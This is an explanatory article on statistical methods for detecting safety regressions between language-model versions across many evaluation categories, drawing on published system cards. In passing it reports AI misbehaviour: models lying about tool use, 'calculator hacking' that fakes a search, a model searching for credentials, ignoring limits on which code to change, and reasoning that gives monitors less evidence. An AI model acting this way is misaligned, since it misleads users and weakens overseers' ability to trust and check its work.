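# Testing for safety regressions across many evaluation categories by combining sum-type and max-type tests

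## Comparing two model versions across many safety categories

A safety evaluation suite is a set of prompts that a developer or outside tester gives a language model to measure how often it responds unsafely. Most suites divide their prompts into categories, each covering one type of harm, method of attack or language. When a developer updates a model, running the suite on the old and new versions gives evidence on whether the new one is less safe. The new version has a safety regression if its rate of unsafe responses is higher than the old version's in at least one category.

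A regression can be dense, with a small worsening over many categories, or sparse, with a larger worsening confined to a few. A sum-type test adds up the evidence over all categories and suits dense regressions, while a max-type test uses only the most extreme category and suits sparse ones. A combined test uses both to reach one decision. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, built tests of both types at Amazon to check whether cheaper ways of running a model reduce its accuracy. No published safety evaluation appears to use the full procedure, so the case for it rests on statistical theory, measurements from related problems and calculation.

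### From a response to a changed outcome

A suite needs a grader, which labels each response safe or unsafe. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for regression testing of AI agents, calls this an "evaluator" and defines it as a function that takes an input and an output and returns 1 if the output is acceptable and 0 if it is not. A grader can be a fixed rule, such as a keyword search, but in safety work it is usually another language model with written instructions.

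Reducing a free-text response to one of two values takes some judgment. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) sorted replies to questions about self-interest into those that seek extra resources, those that decline them and those that hedge, and counted only the declining ones as aligned. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes deliberately conservative grading, in which the grader flagged many responses about illegal drugs for their procedural detail even though they discouraged drug use. The card reports a "harmless response rate" over 16 policy areas in seven languages, which gives 112 categories if each pairing of area and language counts as one.

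Both versions need the same grader, because its verdicts depend heavily on the wording of its instructions. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tried twelve sets of instructions on a single grading model. The harmful-response rate of one tested model, DeepSeek V3, ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, and across the six tested models most of the variation came from rewording alone. A comparison that changed the grader between versions could therefore report a twenty-point regression in an unchanged model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that scores from its earlier cards are generally not comparable with new ones, since policies, graders and datasets change over time. Kaplan argues that a grader's biases cancel in a before-and-after comparison as long as they stay the same, unless the change in the model falls entirely within the grader's blind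 spots.

Both versions should also answer the same prompts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of one student who scores 50% on this year's exam and another who scores 60% on last year's. The second student may have had easier questions, so the ten-point gap would mean more if both had taken the same exam. Wang calculates that on a coding benchmark of 164 questions, two models that each get about half right must differ by 11 points for the gap to be significant in an unpaired analysis. Pairing their results by question lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to 2–4.

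*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) compared two models without pairing, sending each of its 1,250 prompts to only one of them. It found a difference of 0.56 percentage points in the rate of harmful responses. The unpaired comparison gave a 95% confidence interval of −3.73 to +5.14 points, which is compatible with a serious gap in either direction. The study lists the unmatched prompts as a limitation.

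Pairing compares the two versions' results on each prompt. On most prompts, both versions are safe or both are unsafe, and these prompts carry no information about which version is worse. The rest are changed outcomes, where one version is safe and the other unsafe. Let *b* be the number of newly unsafe prompts and *c* the number of newly safe ones. The rise in the unsafe rate is then *b* − *c* divided by the total number of prompts.

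Pairing helps more when fewer outcomes change. Kübler and colleagues work through a typical case in which a model gets half its answers right and 10% of outcomes change. Treating the two scores as independent would then overstate the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2. Safety suites will often gain less. If 10% of responses are unsafe and 10% of outcomes change, the same calculation gives a factor of about 1.3.

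### Testing a single category

A model's graded answers can change even when the model hasn't got worse. When Kübler and colleagues reran an unchanged model with the same command, 1.3% of its graded answers flipped. Moving the model to different hardware or serving software, which in theory shouldn't affect its answers, flipped up to 2.8%. Storing it at lower numerical precision flipped 8.7%, with no significant loss of accuracy. The useful evidence of a regression is therefore whether more answers flipped from right to wrong than from wrong to right, since the total number of flips doesn't measure how much worse the model got.

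If 20 of the 200 prompts in a category change outcome between two model versions, 15 from safe to unsafe and 5 from unsafe to safe, the unsafe rate rises by five percentage points. That rise could be a regression or chance.

The null hypothesis is the assumption that the category has not got worse. At its boundary, where the two versions are equally safe, each changed outcome is as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. Twenty tosses give 15 or more heads with probability 2.1%, and this is the p-value: the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. Had the split been 14 to 6, the p-value would have been 5.8%. (The category score used in later calculations, *b* − *c* divided by the square root of *b* + *c*, is an approximate shortcut to the same comparison.)

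A p-value of 2.1% describes how well the data fit the hypothesis that the model is unchanged. It does not mean there is a 2.1% chance that the model is unchanged, a misreading that Wasserstein and Lazar warn against in *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, written for the American Statistical Association. Calculating that chance would require further assumptions. The p-value also doesn't measure how much harm a regression would do, because with enough prompts even a trivial change gives a tiny p-value.

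An evaluator chooses a threshold in advance, commonly 5%, and reports a regression when the p-value is at or below it. The threshold limits the false alarm rate, which is the probability of reporting a regression when there is none. Lowering the threshold reduces this rate but also reduces power, the probability of reporting a real regression, so a test with few false alarms can still be a poor one.

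If the true unsafe rate in the category rises by 19 points, about 38 newly unsafe prompts are added to the 10 that would have appeared anyway. Any reasonable test would detect the resulting split of 48 to 10. But a rise of 0.7 points adds only about 1.4 prompts, and a test at the 5% level would flag the category about 9% of the time, hardly more often than if the rate had not changed. By the power formula that Kübler and colleagues use, detecting a change this small with 80% power would require about 13,000 prompts in that category.

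Reassuring results need careful reading because a test with low power can miss a real regression. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra generally improved on its predecessor in tests with disallowed image requests, and that "the regression on hate is not statistically significant". That result does not rule out a real regression on hate. In drug regulation, FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) notes that failing to reject a null hypothesis does not establish it, and names too small a sample as one possible cause of the failure.

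### A suite of 100 categories

The rest of the argument uses an invented suite, so that its properties are known. It has 100 categories of 200 prompts each, 20,000 in all. In each category, about 20 outcomes change between versions even when nothing has got worse, about 10 in each direction. This 10% rate is a little above the 8.7% that Kübler and colleagues saw in their harmless low-precision variant, though their benchmarks measured accuracy rather than safety, and a real update may well change more outcomes. We assume for now that chance variation is independent across categories.

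Two regressions can befall this suite.

| | Dense regression | Sparse regression |
|---|---|---|
| Categories affected | all 100 | 1 |
| Rise in unsafe rate where affected | about 0.7 points | about 19 points |
| Extra failures in the whole suite | about 139 | about 38 |
| Expected *b* against *c* in an affected category | 11.4 against 10 | 48 against 10 |
| Rise in the overall unsafe rate | 0.70 points | 0.19 points |

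The dense regression produces more than three times as many extra failures as the sparse one, but no single category looks unusual. The sparse regression could mean that a model has largely stopped refusing one kind of request. Either could be worse, depending on what the categories contain, and a developer would want to know about both.

### Why the average and the category-by-category check both fail

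The most common way to compare versions is by the overall average, which can detect the dense regression. If two versions are equally safe but 2,000 prompts change outcome, the number of newly unsafe prompts minus the number of newly safe ones has a standard deviation of about 45, the square root of 2,000. The dense regression's 139 extra failures are therefore about three standard deviations above zero.

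The sparse regression adds 38 unsafe responses, which raises the overall unsafe rate by 0.19 percentage points, less than the standard deviation of 0.22 points. A test of the average at the 5% level would detect the change about one time in five, even though the unsafe rate in the affected category rose by 19 points. Adding prompts in the other 99 categories would make detection less likely, because they add noise and no signal.

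Kaplan fine-tuned small models on subtly harmful advice and found that a single overall score would have missed the resulting shift, which affected particular dimensions of behaviour. Cacioli (2026) points out in *Beyond the Mean* that a two-point change in an average can come from a small uniform shift, from a large shift on a minority of questions, or from gains and losses that nearly offset each other. An update that makes one category much worse and several others slightly better can even lower the overall unsafe rate.

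Testing 100 unchanged categories separately at the 5% level gives five false alarms on average, and the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Clinical trials have the same problem. The FDA calculates that a trial with ten independent outcomes, each with a 2.5% chance of a false success, has a 22% chance of at least one. The size of an apparent change can also mislead. In an unchanged suite of this kind, the worst of the 100 categories will typically show an apparent rise of five or six points, enough to start an investigation if someone looked at that category alone.

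Testing each category separately does not reveal the dense regression either. The regression raises the expected number of flagged categories from five to about nine, but an evaluator who follows up each flag on its own will find unconvincing cases, about half of which would have been flagged without the regression.

Researchers still use uncorrected tests. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) compares three models pairwise on ten safety scenarios and states that it does not correct for the resulting thirty tests. Its largest differences, with p-values as small as 10⁻⁵⁷, would survive any correction. But it also marks a difference between rates of 4.1% and 9.3% in one scenario as significant, with a p-value of 0.016. Correcting for just the ten scenarios would lower the threshold to 0.005, and this difference would no longer be significant. The disclosure matters because, according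 to Wasserstein and Lazar, readers cannot interpret a p-value without knowing at least how many analyses the researchers ran.

The standard strict remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. This keeps the probability of one or more false alarms at or below 5%, however the tests depend on each other. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of how safely AI agents use tools, applied the correction to 18 comparisons, giving a threshold of 0.0028. Sixteen results remained significant, and two, with p-values of 0.007 and 0.017, did not. The correction removed few results because the effects in the study were large.

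With 100 categories, the threshold falls to 0.0005. A category with 20 changed outcomes needs at least 18 newly unsafe ones to meet it. The sparse regression, with 48 newly unsafe outcomes against 10 newly safe ones, still meets it easily. The dense regression moves each category only from an even split to about 11.4 against 10, so at most about one comparison in eight would have any category that meets the threshold. An evaluator who relies on the correction will usually conclude that there was no regression, even though the data contain 139 additional unsafe responses.

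The evaluator also cannot choose a method after seeing the results. Using both the average and the corrected category check, each at 5%, and reporting a regression if either detects one can push the false alarm rate towards 10%. The evaluator therefore needs a single decision rule for the whole suite, fixed before anyone sees the results. The rule tests the global null hypothesis that no category has got worse. It must have a known false alarm rate, say 5%, and reasonable power against both dense and sparse regressions, because nobody knows beforehand which kind an update will cause.

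## How safety changes between real model versions are spread

How much an evaluator should worry about each kind of regression depends on how safety changes when developers update real models. Few developers publish category results for two versions side by side. OpenAI has published the most, and its tables contain both kinds of regression and many improvements.

### Small losses in most categories

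OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) compares two updated models with their predecessors in 13 categories. GPT-5.1 Thinking reasons before it answers, and GPT-5.1 Instant is more conversational. The prompts represent difficult conversations from real use, and each score is the percentage of responses that did not break OpenAI's content policies.

| Category | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking | Change in points | Change in points for Instant since October |
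|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit, non-violent | 86.5 | 86.0 | −0.5 | +4.6 |
| Personal data | 96.6 | 100.0 | +3.4 | 0.0 |
| Harassment | 81.5 | 74.7 | −6.8 | +9.1 |
| Sexual | 90.6 | 89.5 | −1.1 | −3.4 |
| Extremism | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| Hate | 88.3 | 83.9 | −4.4 | +9.1 |
| Violence | 94.6 | 93.0 | −1.6 | −1.5 |
| Sexual, minors | 95.3 | 90.1 | −5.2 | −0.4 |
| Illicit, violent | 95.4 | 93.4 | −2.0 | +5.6 |
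| Self-harm, intent | 95.9 | 95.8 | −0.1 | +1.6 |
| Self-harm, instructions | 97.9 | 95.0 | −2.9 | +0.7 |
| Mental health | 46.6 | 68.4 | +21.8 | −6.1 |
| Emotional reliance | 81.2 | 78.5 | −2.7 | −4.1 |

The Thinking model got worse in ten categories and better in two. Its plain average fell only from 88.5% to 88.3%, because the large gain on mental health offset nearly all the losses. Without mental health, the average fell by two points. OpenAI judged the two versions comparable overall and described the regressions on harassment, hate and sexual content as light.

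If each of the twelve categories that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, there would have been about a 1.9% chance of ten or more falling. This calculation is crude because it counts a fall of 0.1 points the same as one of 6.8, but it suggests a dense regression, which no single row is enough to establish.

A better test needs the number of prompts in each category, which OpenAI does not give. If the two scores are independent, the drop in the harassment score would be about 1.6 times the standard error (the typical size of a chance difference) with 200 prompts, and 3.7 times with 1,000. The gain in the personal data score could come from a single prompt out of 29.

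On prompts that include images, however, the Thinking model's self-harm score fell by four points with the same update, from 97.6% to 93.6%, while none of the other five categories fell by more than 1.4 points.

Whether an evaluator finds a regression also depends on which earlier version they compare against. GPT-5.1 Instant did better than the August 2025 version of its predecessor in all 13 categories. Compared with the October version, it did better in seven and worse in five, including a loss of 6.1 points on mental health, although its average rose by 1.3 points.

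### Test prompts and real use

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how a new OpenAI model would behave by having it write the next reply in ChatGPT conversations with an older model. They ran the same automated graders on these replies and, after release, on real conversations with the new model. The study covers 20 categories of misbehaviour and about 1.3 million conversations from four model versions.

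Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rate of misbehaviour in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 of the 20 categories, rising in seven and falling in four. Lying about tool use rose from 65 to 207 cases per 100,000 responses, while needless requests for confirmation fell from 45 to 18.

This update can count as sparse or dense, depending on the scale. In relative terms, the changes were widespread, and extremist content rose about fivefold. In absolute terms, extremist content rose by fewer than four cases per 100,000, while lying about tools accounts for 142 of the net increase of 239 cases across all 20 categories.

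Williams and colleagues also list the models' scores on OpenAI's difficult test prompts for nine categories of harmful content. The table below shows how many categories got worse or better at each update.

| Update | On test prompts | In real use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 8 worse, 0 better, 1 unchanged | 5 worse, 4 better |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 0 worse, 8 better, 1 unchanged | 3 worse, 6 better |
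| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 6 worse, 2 better, 1 unchanged | 6 worse, 3 better |

On the test prompts, the categories tended to change in the same direction. This is the best published evidence that dense changes happen, although grading errors common to all categories could produce the same pattern. In real use, the directions were more mixed. The test prompts predicted them correctly in only 16 of 27 cases, and the simulated conversations did so in 20.

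A model update can change safety slightly on test prompts but much more in real use. Regressions on test prompts were "light" after the update to GPT-5.1, but in real use hateful responses rose from 11.4 to 38.0 per 100,000 and harassment from 32.0 to 70.4. The model also became more helpful to people planning violence on test prompts, while the rate of such responses in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000.

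The update to GPT-5.4 shows what checking categories one at a time can miss. OpenAI described the model as generally on par with GPT-5.2 and named two statistically significant improvements, on non-violent illicit activity and self-harm. On the same test prompts, six other categories got worse by 0.8 to 7.8 points, and five of those six also got worse in real use. Some of the changes in real use were small enough to be noise, so the evidence is only suggestive, but sum-type tests are designed to detect this kind of pattern.

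Rates in real use also drift while the model stays the same, because users and their requests change. Williams and colleagues found that for the median category, drift within one version's deployment was larger than the change from one version to the next, but the largest changes between versions exceeded the largest drifts. They caution that OpenAI also adjusted the models' standing instructions during deployment, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Still, the result is consistent with most categories changing little at an update and a few changing a lot. It is also another reason to give both versions the same prompts.

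The study's worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. GPT-5.2 did this 11 times per 100,000 responses. The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments. No statistical test of the simulated replies could have caught this regression, because those replies showed an improvement.

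### Losses concentrated in one place

The clearest sparse regression appears in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which covers a flagship model, Sol, and two cheaper ones, Terra and Luna. On prompts asking for gratuitous gore, GPT-5.5 responded safely 80.0% of the time, Sol 70.8%, Terra 60.0% and Luna 58.5%. Terra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 in all seven other categories, so its average fell by only 0.3 points despite a 20-point drop on gore. That drop is about the size of the sparse regression in the invented suite, although Terra, as a cheaper model, is not a simple update of GPT-5.5.

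Even a drop this large may not be conclusive. OpenAI again gives no prompt counts, but 65 is the smallest number of prompts that fits all seven scores in the gore row. If there were 65 prompts with one response each, unsafe responses doubled from 13 to 26. The category score then depends on how many individual outcomes changed. If Terra failed on the same 13 prompts as GPT-5.5 and on 13 more, the score is 3.6. If it passed those 13 and failed on 26 others, the score is 2.1. A Bonferroni correction for eight categories requires a score of about 2.5, which only the first case reaches. Publishing *b* and *c* for each category would show whether the drop is significant.

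In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the score on extremism fell from 100% to 92.5%. This score and those of later models are consistent with a set of 53 prompts, of which the newer model failed four. Since the older model had no failures, all four changed outcomes went from safe to unsafe, which gives a p-value of 1/16, or 6.3%. A fall of 7.5 points in a category this small is therefore not significant at the 5% level, even before any correction.

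Anthropic's results also point to a concentrated regression. Anthropic reports an overall harmless response rate of 94.67% for Claude Fable 5.1, down from 96.34% for its previous release, Claude Opus 5. More than half of the drop came from requests about illegal substances, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. If the 16 policy areas carry equal weight, the rate for illegal substances must have fallen by at least 13 percentage points.

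Those figures are for the model without the standing instructions it receives in Anthropic's consumer app. With those instructions, Fable 5.1 scored 99.53% and Opus 5 scored 98.54%, so the newer model was safer. A regression test's result applies only to the configuration tested, so a developer that sells access both with and without such instructions needs to test both configurations.

Whether a regression looks dense or concentrated also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the suite. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on coding tasks from its own staff, the model misbehaved slightly more than GPT-5.4 in several broad categories. OpenAI then grouped the flagged cases by what the user wanted and what the model did wrong, and traced much of the difference to specific behaviors, such as ignoring limits on which code to change or making changes when the user had only asked a question. The regression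 looked dense across the broad categories because they hid how concentrated it was in fairly narrow ones.

### What developers disclose

Published claims about statistical significance are hard to check. OpenAI writes of GPT-5.5 that "for most categories, regressions are not statistically significant". This implies that some regressions are significant, but OpenAI does not mark which ones in the table.

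For GPT-5.6 Sol's simulated deployment, OpenAI reports using Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two rates from their counts, with a 10% significance threshold and no correction for multiple comparisons. Two changes were significant: disallowed sexual content rose by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, and disallowed mental health responses fell by roughly 40%. With that threshold and no correction, either change could be due to chance. The test was also two-sided, so it could detect improvements as well as regressions. That suits a forecast, but a release check only needs to detect regressions.

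The older model's scores can also change. OpenAI reported a self-harm score of 95.9% for GPT-5.5 at release. Less than three months later, in the GPT-5.6 comparison, it reported 91.7% for GPT-5.5, explaining that such values come from recent versions of older models and that results vary. Sol scored 94.5%, which is a regression from the earlier figure but an improvement on the later one. Rerunning the old version alongside the new one removes part of this problem, provided the old version is the one people used.

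Google reports changes for broad types of test. For example, its model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro lists +0.11% for safety across languages and −0.33% for image inputs. These figures do not show whether the changes were sparse or dense across types of harm.

### What the record supports

This record is small, and selective in at least two ways. It covers only models that developers chose to release, so it leaves out any version whose regressions led them to fix or abandon it. OpenAI also built its test prompts around cases its existing models handled badly. On such prompts, a new model will tend to look better than the old ones even if it is only equally safe overall and has different weaknesses. Both effects probably make regressions look rarer and milder than they are during development, when a regression test would be most useful.

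Even so, one update made eight of nine categories worse on test prompts, while another model's only loss was 20 points on gore. An evaluator therefore has good reason to prepare for both widespread and concentrated regressions. The examples do not show how often each kind occurs, and they involve between 6 and 20 categories, far fewer than the 100 in the invented suite.

They also show that improvements and regressions usually occur together. GPT-6 Astra is a recent example. In simulated office work without added safety instructions, OpenAI found that it caused harmful outcomes in 3.4% of tests, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it improved on all seven types of harm. On 54,218 replayed coding tasks, flags for serious misbehaviour fell from 73 to 34, although Astra was flagged more often for searching for passwords and other credentials. Its written reasoning also gave monitoring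 systems less evidence of misbehaviour (lower monitorability). Because OpenAI judged the coding tasks from that reasoning, the drop in flags may overstate the improvement.

A regression test must therefore account for direction. A test that measured only the size of the changes would flag the update to GPT-5.2, which improved eight of nine categories on test prompts and made none worse. A directional test would avoid that false alarm, but if it is a sum-type test, a large gain in one category can still hide losses in others, as the gain in mental health did in the average for GPT-5.1 Thinking.

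## Turning paired results into one score per category

An evaluator testing a whole suite first needs one score per category that reflects the direction of any change and the strength of the evidence for it. In the earlier example with 200 prompts, 15 outcomes went from safe to unsafe and 5 went the other way. If the old version gave 12 unsafe responses and the new version gave 22, these counts determine the full two-by-two table of results.

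| | New version safe | New version unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Old version safe | 173 | 15 (*b*) |
| Old version unsafe | 5 (*c*) | 7 |

The seven prompts that both versions fail count towards both totals, and the 173 that both handle safely count towards neither. The difference between the totals, 22 − 12 = 10, therefore comes entirely from the prompts whose outcomes changed.

### The exact test and the category score

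The exact one-sided McNemar test adapts a method that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It takes the number of changed outcomes, *n* = *b* + *c*, as fixed. If the two versions are equally safe, *b* follows the binomial distribution for *n* tosses of a fair coin, and the p-value is the probability of at least *b* heads:

p = [C(*n*, *b*) + C(*n*, *b* + 1) + … + C(*n*, *n*)] / 2ⁿ

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The 20 changed outcomes in this category could have gone 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 equally likely ways. Of these, 15,504 have 15 newly unsafe outcomes and another 6,196 have more, which together make up the 2.1% given earlier. If the new version is safer than the old one, a large *b* is even rarer, so the false alarm rate never exceeds the chosen threshold.

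The category score comes from the same distribution. With *n* fair tosses, *b* has mean *n*/2 and standard deviation √*n*/2. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives

z = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*)

For this category, z is 10/√20, or 2.24. A standard normal variable exceeds this 1.3% of the time, less than the exact 2.1%. McNemar's original statistic is the square of z, so it is the same for a split of 15 to 5 as for 5 to 15. Kübler and colleagues keep the sign to detect only deterioration, which halves the p-value whenever the new model did worse.

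Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) have already used the exact test in safety work. In *SafeStart*, they compared nine models with faster variants on 472 harmful requests. Each model sends each piece of text through a few of its many "expert" subnetworks, and operators can speed it up by running fewer experts. When a jailbreak told one model, Qwen1.5-MoE, not to refuse, running three experts instead of four raised its rate of harmful responses from 46.6% to 65.0%. Its accuracy on a general knowledge benchmark fell by less than two points, so an accuracy check would have given little warning.

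The coin-toss calculation assumes that results on different prompts change independently. If a category contains ten paraphrases of one request, all ten results may change together, and the test will count one piece of evidence ten times. An evaluator can remove near-duplicates beforehand, or average the results within each group of paraphrases and treat the group as one prompt.

### What pairing gains

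The gain from pairing depends on how often the two versions fail on the same prompts. Let *u* be the unsafe rate, *f* the share of outcomes that change between versions and *N* the number of prompts. If the versions are equally safe, the difference between their unsafe rates has a variance of *f*/*N*. An evaluator who treats the two sets of results as independent will calculate 2*u*(1 − *u*)/*N*, which makes the standard error too large by a factor of √(2*u*(1 − *u*)/*f*). For a success rate of 50% and a change rate of 10%, this formula gives the factor of 2.2 that Kübler and colleagues found.

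For a category with 5% unsafe responses and the same change rate, the factor is 0.97, so pairing gains nothing. Two versions whose failures were unrelated would differ on 9.5% of prompts. If both versions have an unsafe rate of 5%, at most 10% of outcomes can change, and that happens only if they never fail on the same prompt. The invented suite's change rate therefore makes sense only for fairly difficult prompts, with unsafe rates of at least 5% and more plausibly 10% or higher.

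If 5% of responses are unsafe but only 2% of outcomes change, the factor is again 2.2. Pairing therefore helps even when a suite has few failures, provided the two versions fail mostly on the same prompts.

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, a 2026 audit of a document-classification dataset, describes an unpaired test of paired results as "both invalid and less powerful". Such a test does assume an independence that the design does not provide, but the loss of power depends on these rates. Pairing is still the better default because it requires no extra work once both versions have answered the same prompts.

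### When few outcomes change

A max-type test over 100 categories with a 5% false alarm rate raises an alarm only if at least one category has a p-value of about 0.0005 or less. The smallest p-value that *n* changed outcomes can produce is 2⁻ⁿ, when all of them go from safe to unsafe. This is 0.00098 for ten changes and 0.00049 for eleven, so a category with fewer than eleven changed outcomes cannot trigger the alarm on its own.

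| Changed outcomes | Newly unsafe outcomes needed | Smallest rise that raises the alarm, with 200 prompts | Chance of this result if nothing got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | impossible | – | – |
| 11 | 11 | 5.5 points | 0.049% |
| 15 | 14 | 6.5 points | 0.049% |
| 20 | 18 | 8 points | 0.020% |
| 30 | 25 | 10 points | 0.016% |
| 40 | 31 | 11 points | 0.034% |

In the invented suite, about one category in 100 will have fewer than eleven changed outcomes by chance. If the change rate were 5% instead of 10%, more than half of the categories would. The problem is worse in small categories, because eleven new failures among 50 prompts is a rise of 22 percentage points.

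Dividing a suite more finely makes this harder. Each time the number of categories doubles, each category needs about one more unanimous outcome but has half as many prompts. If the invented suite were split into 1,000 categories of 20 prompts, a category would need at least 15 changed outcomes, when it would normally have two.

Some subjects produce far more chance changes than others. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, repeatedly gave 876 harmful prompts to open models and sorted the responses into refusals, partial answers and full compliance. Of 112 requests involving copyright, 89% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of 20 responses to the same prompt received the same label. None of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable. When nothing is wrong, a stable category will often have too few changed outcomes to raise an alarm, but the test can still detect a regression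 there. If almost no outcomes change by chance, eleven new failures are enough to raise an alarm, whereas a noisier category needs a larger rise.

Small counts also make the normal approximation unreliable. GPT-5.5's four apparent changes on extremism were all for the worse, which gives a category score of 2. The normal approximation gives a p-value of 2.3% for that score, but the exact p-value is 6.3%. The difference also matters at stricter thresholds. When 18 changed outcomes split 16 to 2, the normal p-value is 0.00048 and the exact one is 0.00066. If all 100 categories had 18 changed outcomes, a max-type test with the normal threshold would have a false alarm rate of 6.4% instead of the intended 5%.

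The exact test is instead too strict, because *b* can take only whole values. With 20 changed outcomes in every category, requiring 18 newly unsafe ones gives a false alarm rate of only 2% for the whole suite. This is below the allowed 5%, so the test loses power to detect real regressions.

A compromise is the mid-p value, which subtracts half the probability of the observed result from the exact p-value. For the split of 15 to 5, it is 1.3%. *TRIAGE*, a review of methods for assessing medical AI, notes that analysts often prefer this version in small to moderate samples. The main evidence for it comes from *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013), which calculated two-sided false alarm rates in 9,595 scenarios with a 5% threshold. The mid-p test's rate never exceeded 5%. The normal approximation's rate exceeded 5% in 29% of scenarios, though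 never by more than 0.4 percentage points, while the exact test's rate averaged only 2%. The paper advises against ever using the exact test.

That advice does not carry over to the worst of 100 categories. Fagerland and colleagues examined only the 5% threshold, and at 0.0005 the mid-p adjustment can make a large difference. If ten outcomes change and all ten get worse, the mid-p value is 0.00049, which would raise the alarm, but this happens by chance with probability 0.00098. If every category had ten changed outcomes, the suite's false alarm rate would be 9.3%. The number of changed outcomes varies in practice, which would lower this rate, but an evaluator who wants a guarantee for the worst category should use exact p-values.

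The category score z works better in a sum than its small-sample p-values might suggest. If the versions are equally safe, z has mean zero and variance one whenever at least one outcome changed. With a single changed outcome, for example, z is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The normal approximation fails mainly in the tails, which matter much more for a maximum than for a sum of many scores.

When no outcomes change, z is zero divided by zero. Fagerland and colleagues set the p-value to 1 in this case. For a sum, the natural choice is a score of zero, but the evaluator must then leave the category out of the sum's variance, since a constant zero adds none. Seeing no changes does not prove that the category is unaffected. If the 200 prompts are a random sample of possible requests, the true change rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence.

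### How many prompts a category needs

The required number of prompts depends on the smallest rise that the evaluator wants to detect, on the change rate and on how strict the threshold is. Rearranging the power formula of Kübler and colleagues gives

*N* = *f* (t₁ + t₂)² / δ²

where δ is the rise in the unsafe rate, t₁ is the normal threshold for the permitted false alarm rate and t₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. The change rate *f* must include the new failures that the regression itself adds. With the invented suite's 10% of chance changes, the approximate requirements are as follows.

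| Rise in unsafe rate | Prompts needed if the category is tested alone at 5% | Prompts needed at 0.05%, as the worst of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,900 | 5,100 |
| 5 points | 370 | 1,000 |
| 10 points | 120 | 340 |
| 15 points | 70 | 190 |

Making the threshold 100 times stricter requires less than three times as many prompts. Halving the rise to be detected has a larger effect, roughly tripling the number of prompts needed. With 200 prompts per category, a max-type test can reliably detect a rise of about 15 points in one category, so it would catch the 19-point sparse regression but miss most five-point regressions.

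Reducing chance variation also reduces the number of prompts needed. If only 1% of outcomes changed by chance, detecting a five-point rise at the stricter threshold would take about 410 prompts instead of 1,000. *Mind the GAP* used an unpaired design with about 252 results per group and could detect only differences of at least 10 to 13 points.

A category with too few prompts to detect the rise being tested for should not count as passing. Bhardwaj proposes a third verdict, "inconclusive", for tests with too few trials. This verdict would distinguish a category with 200 stable prompts from one with 20, even if neither produced a significant result.

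### Several responses per prompt

A model's outcome on a prompt can vary from run to run because most systems choose words partly at random, to a degree controlled by the "temperature" setting. Larsen ran each prompt five times at each temperature. At 1.0, 13–24% of prompts received more than one label, depending on the model. Even at zero, where the model should always choose its most likely next word, 5–12% did. Some of this variation came from the grader, which gave mixed labels to 9 of the 154 prompts on which one model's five responses were identical.

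Reruns are still needed when the temperature is set to zero. When Potraghloo and colleagues reran unchanged models at that setting with the prompts in a different order, the net rate of harmful responses moved by as much as 2.75 points. Users may also not be running the model at temperature zero.

Averaging several responses to each prompt reduces this noise. Wang separates the variance of a paired comparison into a part that comes from the choice of prompts and a part that comes from random variation in the responses. With *R* responses per prompt, only the second part shrinks:

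variance = (prompt variance + response variance / *R*) / *N*

On a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, Wang found that the standard error from the choice of problems was typically less than half of that from the responses. If it were exactly half, sampling four responses per problem instead of one would reduce the total variance by 60%, the same reduction as having 2.5 times as many problems. Using four times as many problems with one response each would require the same number of responses but reduce the variance by 75%. Repeated sampling is therefore most useful when good prompts are scarce. Wang's data concern correct answers, and the ratio between the two standard errors may differ for safety.

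An evaluator must combine repeated responses before testing. Suppose 20 outcomes change, 12 for the worse and 8 for the better, giving an unremarkable score of 0.9. Ten reruns at temperature zero then all produce the same results. The reruns add no information, but counting them separately gives a split of 120 to 80 and a score of 2.8, with a p-value of about 0.2%. Kübler and colleagues use this kind of example to show why repeated responses are not independent evidence.

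*Mind the GAP* treated three runs of each test as independent, and acknowledges that this made its standard errors too small. As a check, it repeated the analysis with one randomly chosen run per test. Of the 16 comparisons that were significant after correction, 13 remained significant across 100 random selections.

The solution is to calculate *d*, the new version's average unsafe rate minus the old version's, for each prompt. The category score is then the sum of *d* across prompts divided by the square root of the sum of *d*². With one response per prompt, *d* is 1 if the response became unsafe, −1 if it became safe and 0 if its safety didn't change, so the formula reduces to the original score.

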